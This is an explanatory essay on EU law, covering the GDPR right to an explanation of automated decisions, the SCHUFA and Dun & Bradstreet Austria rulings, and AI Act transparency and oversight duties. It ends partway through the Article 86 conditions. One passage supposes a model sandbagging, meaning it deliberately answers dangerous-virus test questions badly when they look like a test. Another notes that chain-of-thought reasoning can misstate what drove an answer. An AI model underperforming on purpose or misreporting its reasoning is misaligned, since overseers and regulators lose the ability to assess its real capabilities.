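# Legal explainability duties and safety interpretability in European AI law

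## Two laws and two reasons to explain an AI system

Two European Union regulations (laws that apply directly in every member state) govern how organisations must account for their artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), adopted in 2016, has applied since 2018 and covers the handling of information about people. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets out which uses of AI are banned, which checks a system must pass before sale, and what the makers of the most capable models must do about the dangers those models pose.

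Explaining an AI system can meet two different needs. Someone whom a bank or an employer has turned down on an algorithm's advice may want to know why, and may want to contest the decision. An *explanation of a decision* is information that helps the person do both. A company about to release a very capable model may want to know whether the model could, for example, help a criminal build a weapon, or whether it behaves well only while its developers are testing it. *Safety interpretability* is the study of the inside of a model to find or rule out dangerous capabilities, hidden aims or deception. The two are easy to confuse because both are called explaining AI.

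### Who has duties under the GDPR

The GDPR aims, under Article 1, to protect the fundamental rights and freedoms of natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies), in particular their right to the protection of personal data. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a payment record or an address, according to the text reproduced in Advisera's *EU GDPR Chapter 1 Article 4*. The law calls that person the data subject. The GDPR is not specific to AI, and its basic duties are the same whether a neural network or a spreadsheet scores people.

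Most of those duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. A bank that scores its own customers is a controller, and a credit reference agency that scores other firms' customers can be one too. Under Article 3, set out in *Chapter I* from the CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority, the GDPR covers processing in the context of an establishment in the Union, even if the processing happens elsewhere. The GDPR also covers controllers outside the Union that offer goods or services to people in it or monitor their behaviour there.

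### Systems and models in the AI Act

The AI Act is structured like product law, as RTR, the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator, notes in its list of the Act's actors. The two actors that matter most for explanation are the provider and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as one that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

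RTR's list of actors does not include the people an AI system affects, whom the Act calls affected persons. *Article 86* of the Act still lets them obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when they face certain adverse decisions based on a high-risk system's output, but only to the extent that other Union law does not already provide that right.

A lender that buys scoring software and runs it on applicants is both a controller under the GDPR and a deployer under the AI Act. It must comply with both laws, because Article 2(7) of the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two narrow exceptions (consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*).

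The Act sets different rules for AI systems and AI models. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model is an essential component of a system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. For example, a company can build a system such as a chat service or credit-scoring tool on a model such as a large language model.

The strictness of the rules for AI systems depends on their intended use. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight sensitive areas and includes credit scoring and recruitment. It is also high-risk if it works as a safety component of certain products that other EU law regulates, such as medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and give deployers instructions for use. An estimate from the time of the original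 proposal put the share of AI systems without any requirements at 85 per cent. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for regulated products, the dates given in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

For AI models, the Act's duties depend on capability. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. Its provider has documentation and copyright duties under Article 53, whatever anyone later builds with it. Article 55 adds duties if the model carries *systemic risk*. In essence, this is a risk specific to capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models. It must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or through harm to such things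 as public health, security or fundamental rights. The European Commission notes that the Act presumes a model has capabilities at this level if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on a computer).

Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them by methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, which deliberately tries to draw out harmful behaviour. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, confirm that only the Commission supervises these models. National authorities keep most of the supervision of high-risk systems.

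One product can fall under all of these rules, with the duties spread over several companies. Suppose a laboratory trains a very capable language model, a software company builds a credit-scoring tool on it, and a bank uses the tool. The laboratory is responsible for the model under Articles 53 and 55. The software company, which the Act calls a "downstream provider", is responsible for the high-risk system. The bank has a deployer's duties under the Act and a controller's duties under the GDPR. The loan applicant is likely to deal only with the bank.

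### The Code of Practice

Article 55 specifies what a provider must achieve but very little about how, because "the state of the art" does not refer to a particular method. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office drafted it through three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants, and it was published on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the one on safety and security is only for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

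Signing the Code is voluntary because the Code is not a law and, in the European Commission's words, "does not impose obligations". The binding duties are in Articles 53 and 55, which apply to every provider in their scope, whether or not it has signed. Signing changes how a provider demonstrates compliance. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* describes the Commission's opinion of 1 August 2025, issued one day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, which confirmed that the Code meets the requirements of the two articles. The AI Office now focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code, while other providers must demonstrate compliance by some other adequate means.

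xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has done some of each. It signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must find another way to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole document, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list.

The Code is voluntary, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines. For most of the leading Western developers, the Code is the agreed account of how to fulfil those duties. These companies therefore have a strong reason to adopt a method of examining models if the Code gives weight to it, and much less reason if the Code does not mention it.

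### Looking at outputs and looking inside

The technical vocabulary is easiest to learn on a model small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a phone company scores applicants on two facts: L, the number of late payments in the past year, and Y, the number of years at the current address. The model makes two calculations:

h = max(0, 2L − Y)

score = 10 − 3h

It doubles the number of late payments, subtracts the years at the address and replaces any negative result with zero. It then subtracts three times that value from 10. The company refuses anyone whose score is below zero.

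The fixed numbers in these formulas (2, −1, −3 and 10) are the model's *weights*. Training adjusts them until the scores fit the records of past customers, and they are the same for every applicant. An *activation* is an intermediate value that the model computes for one input. For example, an applicant with three late payments and one year at her address gets the activation h = 5. Her score is 10 − 3 × 5 = −5, so the company refuses her. Weights and activations together make up the *model internals*.

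A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output, produced afterward by a separate method. One simple method removes each input in turn and measures how the score changes. Setting the late payments to zero raises the applicant's score from −5 to 10, a change of 15 points. Setting the years at her address to zero lowers it to −8, a change of 3. The method therefore ranks late payments far above years at her address. Getting this ranking only requires running the model a few times and comparing the results, without looking at its weights or activations.

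*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. For this model, "We refused you because of your late payments" is faithful, but "We refused you because of your age" is not, since age never enters the calculation. Some explanations fall in between. In the ranking, the address appears hardly to matter, yet two more years at that address would have raised the score to 1 and won the applicant her contract, as one fewer late payment would have done. Every figure in the ranking is correct, but an applicant who relied on it would overlook a change that would have reversed the decision.

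Language models add another kind of account, the *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A language model judging the same application might write that three late payments in a year suggest a high risk, and then recommend refusal. This reads like an explanation and may be a faithful one. But if deleting the late payments from the file leaves the recommendation unchanged, and then changing the postcode reverses it, the written reasoning did not describe what drove the answer.

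Anyone can read the internals of a two-line model, so explaining its decision to the applicant is nearly the same as inspecting its mechanism. That is not true of large language models, which can have billions of weights. An engineer cannot tell from reading those weights what the model will do. Post-hoc methods avoid this difficulty by relating inputs to outputs, while interpretability researchers try to work out what the weights and activations represent.

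### Four questions about any duty to explain

To compare two duties, it helps to ask who is entitled to the information, when it is due, what it is for, and whether it concerns one decision, a system's outputs in general, or a whole model.

In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that specialises in such assessments, had found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was in fact good, according to the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

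Here the customer herself has a claim against Dun & Bradstreet, although it was the operator that turned her away. If she asks after the decision, the company must tell her which of her data went into that particular decision and how. The EU's highest court held in February 2025 that this information is meant to let her understand and challenge the result, in a ruling summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), notes that people often need such information before they can use any of their other rights.

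Suppose a developer tests a new model that falls under Article 55 before release by asking it a hundred questions about handling dangerous viruses, and it gets thirty right. The model may lack the knowledge. It may also have the knowledge but answer badly because training has left it with a tendency to do so when the wording of a question suggests a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer cannot tell which explanation is right from the answers alone, but might be able to from the model's activations, if the model processes a question it cannot answer differently from one it is getting wrong on purpose.

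Customers have no right to the result of this check. The developer needs it for its own decision, and the AI Office is the outside body entitled to an account of it. The result concerns the whole model, including uses that nobody has thought of yet, and is meant to prevent harm to people who may never use the product.

It is harder to determine when the information is due. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, but release day is too late for a developer to start looking for hidden abilities. The Code sets a deadline for its signatories, who complete a full risk assessment and send the AI Office a report before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial summary. The summary also mentions safety margins for "under-elicitation", which means that tests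 fail to bring out everything a model can do. A margin allows for the possibility that the score of thirty is too low, but does not explain why the model scored thirty. Finding that out would require further investigation, perhaps inside the model.

A provider could offer an inspection of model internals as a state-of-the-art evaluation under Article 55, though the article does not explicitly require one. European law already gave people a claim to explanations of decisions before the Code existed. The question is whether the Code, in spelling out what Article 55 requires, moved European policy toward inspecting model internals.

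## The GDPR right to an explanation of an automated decision

Four articles of the GDPR deal with automated decisions, and one sentence in its preamble mentions explaining them, but no article is titled "right to explanation". For more than eight years, lawyers disagreed over whether these passages together give a customer refused by such a decision an enforceable right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that they do, and the judgment now defines what such a customer can expect to learn.

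### What the articles grant

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling means any automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. The preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and online recruiting with no human involvement.

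Article 22(2) allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, when Union or member state law authorises them, or when the person has given explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on contract or consent must provide safeguards that at least let the person have a human intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must lay down the safeguards. Under Article 22(4), a controller may base automated decisions on sensitive data, such as health records or religious beliefs, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest that have a basis in law.

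Article 22 does not expressly require a controller to explain its decision. The duty to inform comes from Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h), which use the same wording. The controller must tell the person that automated decision-making of the kind in Article 22 exists and, "at least in those cases", give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for her.

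Articles 13, 14 and 15 differ in when the person receives the information. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, and the controller must inform her at that moment. Article 14 applies when the data come from someone else, as when a credit agency receives payment records from shops, and the controller then has about a month to inform her. Under Article 15 she must request the information, but can do so at any time, including after a refusal.

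The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of a law's preamble. They give the reasons for the law and help courts interpret it, but are not binding on their own. Recital 71 lists almost the same safeguards as Article 22(3) but adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

"Meaningful information about the logic involved" can mean several things. The phone company with the two-line scoring formula could tell every applicant that it looks at late payments and length of residence, and that a low score may lead to refusal. It could tell the woman it refused that her three late payments outweighed her one year at her address. Or it could give her the formula. All three are information about the logic, but the general notice would not tell her why the company refused her, and the formula would help her only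 if she could work through it.

### The dispute over whether the right exists

The phrase "right to explanation" entered the debate with Goodman and Flaxman's *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016). The two Oxford researchers, writing for computer scientists, said the GDPR would let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They argued briefly that Article 22 requires safeguards and that Articles 13 and 14 entitle people to meaningful information about the logic involved. An earlier version of the paper had based the claim on Recital 71.

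Goodman and Flaxman argued that an explanation would, at a minimum, have to relate a model's inputs to its predictions. Someone could then answer questions such as whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to an applicant from a minority, and which inputs matter most. This is easy for linear models but very hard for neural networks. They saw promise in methods that measure the influence of each input by running a trained model without looking inside it. They also noted that companies can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of global revenue under the GDPR, whichever is greater.

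*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) rebutted this claim within a year. It distinguished explanations of *system functionality* from explanations of a *specific decision*. The first kind covers how a system works in general, including the types of data it considers, its criteria and its decision tree. The second covers the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result, such as the weight of each feature. The paper also distinguished explanations given before a decision from those given after. An explanation given beforehand can describe only the system, because the decision has not yet been made.

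Journalists and researchers were celebrating a right to be told the reasons for a specific decision after it was made. Wachter and colleagues looked for this right in three places in the GDPR and did not find it.

Wachter and colleagues argued that Article 22 contains no right to an explanation, because it lists human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest the decision, but not explanation. Recital 71 cannot create the right, because the CJEU held in 1989 that a recital may cast light on a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". They also inferred from the drafting history that the legislators had deliberately left the right out of the binding text. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed including a right to an explanation of the decision in the article. In 2014 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred to put it in a recital, and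 the final text of 2016 followed the Council. Finally, they argued that it would be unfair for authorities to fine a controller for breaching a duty that no article clearly lays down.

Articles 13 and 14 do not support a right to an explanation of an individual decision, because the controller gives the information they require when it collects the data, or soon afterwards, when it can describe only the system. Both articles also refer to Article 22(1) and (4), but not to the safeguards in Article 22(3).

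Article 15 was harder to dismiss, since a person can invoke it after a refusal. Wachter and colleagues based their argument on its wording and history. "Envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and it would be strange to ask a controller to predict the consequences of a decision it has already taken. The German version refers to the consequences that the controller intends. Recital 71 mentions an explanation "of the decision reached", while Article 15 does not, which suggests that they differ in meaning. The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced had contained a similar right of access, and most member states had read it as a right to general information about a system, with exceptions for trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues admitted that the wording of Article 15 alone could not settle the matter. They called the remaining duty a "right to be informed".

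Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought that both papers had neglected the most important words. Articles 13 to 15 promise meaningful information about the logic involved, and in their view "this is a right to explanation, whether one uses the phrase or not". They judged whether information is meaningful by what the person who receives it, who presumably has no technical training, can do with it. She should understand a decision well enough, for example, to contest it or judge whether she has a discrimination claim. Beyond that minimum they wanted a flexible standard, because a fixed rule that every explanation must list the principal factors might keep companies from using neural networks that they could usefully explain in some other way.

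The two sides disagreed less about the recital than the titles of their papers suggest. Selbst and Powles agreed that Recital 71 is not enforceable by itself and that Article 22 does not create a right to an explanation. They argued that both still support such a right, because the safeguards exist to protect people's rights, which they need information to exercise.

They also criticized the distinction between systems and decisions. A trained model is generally deterministic, which means that the same inputs always give the same output. Anyone with a complete account of the system and a person's data can therefore work out her result. Under the phone company's formula, three late payments and one year at the address always give −5. The objection is correct but has limited practical force, because no applicant will receive a complete account of a large model, and Selbst and Powles accepted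 that the GDPR does not require one. They made a better point about partial accounts. A list of a model's features without their weights might help someone spot an error in her data, but they doubted that it would amount to much of an explanation. It is hard to make information about a system meaningful to a particular person without discussing her own case.

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé also defended the right in 2017, calling it a right to legibility. They read the law as combining transparency with comprehensibility, so a person must be able to understand the information she receives. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale were more sceptical. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they described Article 22 as mainly a right to stop processing until a human reviews a challenged decision. They called the combination of article and recital a "strange mishmash" that courts in different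 member states might read differently.

By then both sides accepted that controllers owed people some information about the logic of automated decisions, but they disagreed over whether that included the reasons for a decision already taken. The purpose of the rules, which is to let people defend themselves, supported including those reasons, while the forward-looking wording and drafting history supported excluding them. The answer depended on how much weight a court would give to each.

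### When a credit score is a decision

The CJEU had to settle who owes the explanation before anyone could define it. Credit agencies claimed that they only sold scores and that the banks made the decisions.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU case better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which elements went into the score or how it weighted them. It added that its contractual partners made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the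 CJEU.

Article 22(1) applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability. The automated calculation met the processing condition because it was profiling. On the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient.

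A score itself counts as an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

The court reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in the woman's protection. The agency would owe her no information under Article 15(1)(h), since it would have decided nothing. The bank would owe her the information but generally could not supply it, because it does not know how the agency calculated the score. Companies could then escape the rules by dividing the work between them.

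The judgment also eases an earlier worry about the word "solely". Wachter and colleagues had suggested that even a trivial human role might take a decision outside Article 22. The European data protection authorities took a stricter view in draft guidelines of 2017, quoted by Selbst and Powles, which required human oversight to be more than a token gesture and to be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. After SCHUFA, the agency's score can be the decision even if a bank employee signs every refusal. But a lender that really weighs the score against other evidence may not draw on it strongly enough for the score to count as the decision. The applicant might then have to look to Article 86 of the AI Act, which Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* discusses alongside the GDPR's provisions.

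The CJEU treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so credit scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions covers it. The only German provision that the Wiesbaden court thought might qualify regulates the use of scores but not their creation, and the court doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

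In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening these conditions as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would recast Article 22(1) and (2) as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and would clarify that a controller can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. It would leave the safeguards in Article 22(3) and the wording of Article 15(1)(h) unchanged, so it would affect when a company may automate a decision more than what it must explain afterwards. The part of the package that became law in July 2026 amends the AI Act, not these articles.

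### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Austrian case about the €10-a-month phone contract began, like SCHUFA, with a company that did not want to explain its score. The customer complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic behind the score. The company challenged the order, claiming that the information was a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, because it had told the customer little more than that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her.

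That decision became final, but the company sent her nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. The customer sued again, and Vienna's administrative court had to decide exactly what the company must hand over.

The court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the customer's data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
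- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

To let the customer check the information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to want a check, because the good score the company had reported to her did not match the profiling behind the decision to refuse her.

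The CJEU began with the wording "meaningful information about the logic involved" and compared the official translations, as Selbst and Powles had done. Some translations emphasise usefulness or relevance, others importance, and the English and German terms can refer to both intelligibility and value. The court treated these meanings as complementary. "Logic" was equally broad, since the Czech and Polish versions use words that mean "procedure" and "principles". Article 12 of the GDPR also requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible, easily accessible and in plain language.

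The CJEU decided the case on the purpose of the right of access, which is to let people exercise their other rights. After an automated decision, those are above all the rights to express their view and to contest the outcome, and people cannot do either effectively without understanding the reasons. Reading Article 15(1)(h) together with Recital 71, the court found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached in the person's case. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain that result.

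The CJEU's ruling is close to Selbst and Powles's position on almost every point, including the view that the quality an explanation needs depends on the use a person can make of it. Wachter and colleagues were right that neither Article 22 nor the recital creates the right on its own. But the ruling contradicts their reading of Article 15, because the right the Court recognised covers both the system and the specific decision. The judges did not discuss the Parliament's abandoned draft or the point about "envisaged" consequences.

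The CJEU also had to decide how much detail the right requires. The expert's list relied heavily on mathematics, and the CJEU held that a company does not meet its duty merely by communicating a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An applicant who received the phone company's full formula, "10 − 3 × max(0, 2L − Y)", might still not understand why it refused her, and real scoring formulas are far longer. The CJEU pointed to the data protection authorities' guidelines, which advise controllers to find simple ways of telling people the rationale or the criteria behind a decision, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm.

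A complex calculation does not excuse a company either. The customer must still be able to understand which of her personal data went into the decision. This makes a caveat in Selbst and Powles more pressing than it was in 2017. They set aside whether technology could deliver what the law required, but noted that companies cannot lawfully make these decisions with a system that cannot do so. A lender that scores people with a neural network now risks using it unlawfully.

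The judgment suggests that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The phone company could say, for example, that it would have accepted her with two late payments instead of three, or with three years at her address instead of one. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell discuss the approach in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, and two of the three had previously denied that the right to an explanation existed. The CJEU did not require counterfactual explanations in every case. Such an explanation may also be insufficient on its own, because it names the data that would have changed the result, while the customer is entitled to understand which data the company used.

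The word "actually" matters here because Dun & Bradstreet had described an equal weighting that produced a good score, while the score behind the refusal was bad. The CJEU gave the customer two remedies. If the company had simply withheld the profile that it sent to the phone operator, she could demand it as her personal data under the general right of access. If the two results differed, the company had to explain the difference and how it had arrived at the result used for the refusal. The explanation has to be faithful in the sense used earlier, so a clear and simple account of a calculation that the company did not use would not be enough.

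The customer may not be able to check that the explanation is faithful. She can verify that her own data are correct, but the CJEU based this on the general right of access, not the right to an explanation. It did not order the company to give her the comparison scores that the expert had asked for. Because those scores are other people's personal data, the judges then considered the question of confidentiality.

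### Trade secrets and other people's data

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had cited secrecy when refusing to disclose details. An Austrian statute also denied people access to their data, as a rule, where access would compromise a business or trade secret.

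The CJEU rejected the Austrian rule because EU law requires competing rights and interests to be balanced case by case, and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. It had applied the same principle in SCHUFA. The right to data protection is not absolute. Under Recital 63, access should not adversely affect trade secrets or software copyright, but a controller should not refuse all information on those grounds.

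A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. The same procedure applies to other people's data, so the Vienna court could look at the comparison scores without passing them to the customer.

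This moves the decision about secrecy from the company to someone independent. A proper explanation also need not contain the formula. A company should often be able to say which data counted against a customer, and what would have changed the result, without giving competitors much to copy.

The procedure can still be slow for the person concerned. The Austrian customer won a final judgment in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still deciding what the company had to tell her.

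### No claim to knowledge of the model

The right applies to a decision about one person and covers how her data was used to reach it. Even the part that concerns "the mechanism" serves this purpose. She can learn that late payments lowered her score and how different they would have had to be to change the result. She cannot demand to know how the model would treat inputs that nobody has submitted, or what its weights represent. A company would not meet its duty by sending her all of this, because the CJEU objects to long technical descriptions.

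The company may not need to know these things either. It has to give a true account of how it used the person's data, and if the model is only two lines long, this requires knowing everything about it. With a larger model, the company can use a post-hoc method to find how changing that data would have altered the result. A lender that scored applicants with a large language model would have to tell a refused applicant why she was refused, but Article 15(1)(h) would not require it to find out what else the model can do.

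## What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

The GDPR right begins when a person asks about a decision, while the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems begin earlier, with the company that builds the system, and require each company in the chain to pass information to the next. The maker of a credit-scoring tool must tell the bank what the tool can and cannot do. The bank must tell applicants that it uses the tool and explain an adverse decision to any who ask. Public authorities can obtain far more information than the bank or the applicant. The July 2026 amendment postponed most of these duties but left their wording largely unchanged.

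### From the provider to the deployer

Article 13 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that its operation is transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe features of the system that help explain its output.

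Suppose a bank buys a tool that gives each loan applicant a score between 0 and 1,000. A score of 412 is of little use to a loan officer on its own. The instructions might state that the score predicts default within a year, that 8% of test applicants with scores near 412 defaulted, and that the test data included few self-employed people. With this information, she can interpret the score and treat it with caution if the applicant is self-employed, but she still can't tell why he scored 412.

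Article 14 covers human oversight of a system while it is in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

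The ability to override a score is of little use to someone who cannot interpret it. If the loan officer does not know what lowered the score to 412, she has no particular reason to overrule it and will probably follow it every time, so her oversight would have no practical effect.

A provider may itself depend on a supplier for information. The software company that builds a scoring tool on a laboratory's language model did not train the model and may know little about its failures. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the software company needs to comply with the Act. The amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from the duty,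 but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release the model openly.

### Whether "interpret" requires an interpretable model

A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from input to output, as with the phone company's two-line formula. If Articles 13 and 14 required such a model, providers could hardly use large neural networks for lending or hiring, but if they require only a usable output, the score of 412 and its instructions might be enough.

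Several parts of the text favour the stricter reading. Article 13 requires transparency in the system's operation, which covers more than its output. Recital 72 adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. The duty to notice malfunctions also supports this reading, because an overseer who sees only scores can spot an absurd score but not a plausible one that the system reached for a bad reason, such as using a postcode as a stand-in for ethnic origin. A bank that must explain its decisions also needs to know something about how the system produced the score.

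The text better supports the looser reading. In both articles, the interpretation requirement applies to the system's output. Article 14 refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available", which makes most sense if the overseer uses a separate tool on a model she could not otherwise understand. The instructions need to describe explanatory features only "where applicable", so the legislators must have foreseen systems without any.

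The drafting history also favours the looser reading. In its negotiating text of June 2023, the European Parliament wanted providers to use all available technical means to make outputs interpretable, and deployers to know enough about how a system works to explain its decisions to the people affected. Neither requirement is in the final Article 13. This argument may not carry much weight in court, though. The Parliament also got less than it asked for in the GDPR negotiations, and the CJEU still found a right to explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* without discussing that history.

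The 2026 amendment offers a better argument that Article 13 does not rule out large language models, even though nobody can trace how their weights produce an answer. It adds an annex with codes for the types of AI that notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify products, may assess. The codes cover systems built on general-purpose models and "Agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It would be odd to prepare to certify high-risk systems built on large language models if Article 13 already prohibited them.

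So the articles probably do not require an interpretable model, but they do require more than a numerical output and a manual. Article 13 ties the degree of transparency to what the provider and deployer need to fulfil their other duties, including competent oversight. An overseer deciding whether to overrule a credit score will usually need some indication of what produced it. How much she needs depends on the use. A system that sorts letters by department calls for less explanation than one that ranks asylum claims.

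The Act puts the duty to explain a decision to the affected person in a different chapter from Article 13, so Article 13 does not include it. A provider could therefore comply with Article 13 and still leave the bank without the information it must give its customers. A careful bank would require that information in the purchase contract.

### Standards and guidelines still to come

The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. In 2023, the Commission requested standards on subjects including transparency and human oversight. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, took on the work. Its draft prEN 18229-1 covers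 logging, transparency and human oversight.

The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the delay was one of the legislators' reasons for postponing the high-risk rules in 2026. A finished standard could settle the meaning of "interpret" for most practical purposes. If it accepted a documented score with clear guidance on the score's limits, few providers would spend money to do more. The standard would not bind the CJEU, which could still read Article 13 more strictly.

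The Commission must also publish guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which include Articles 13 and 14. The Omnibus added Article 26 to this task, so the guidelines must also cover deployers. It set no deadline, though its recitals call on the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. The Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk is further along. In August 2026, Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, was advising companies to study the draft. That guidance will help a company find out whether Article 13 applies to its product, but not what the product's users must be able to interpret.

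### From the deployer to the affected person

Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. Otherwise they may not know, since a bank's refusal letter, for example, may never mention software. Recital 93 adds that the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. None of these notices has to include reasons for a particular decision.

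Article 86 gives "any affected person" the right to the reasons for a decision, subject to conditions, according to the text on the European Commission's website.

Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It excludes critical infrastructure systems, such as those that manage road traffic or the electricity supply. It also excludes AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A patient whose doctor relied on diagnostic software in a medical device therefore has no claim under Article 86.

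Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a system whose use is listed in Annex III as not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment and register the system. Systems that profile people, such as credit-scoring tools, never qualify for this exemption.

**The deployer must have taken a decision on the basis of the output.** The decision need not be fully automated. Recital 171 describes the right to an explanation more narrowly, as applying when a decision is based "mainly" on the output. If a court adopted that standard, an applicant whose low score was one of several reasons for refusal might get no explanation. However, the word "mainly" does not appear in the article, and the recital is not binding.

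**The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects.** Article 22 of the GDPR has almost the same condition, and a court would probably interpret the two alike. Refusing someone a loan or a job should qualify.

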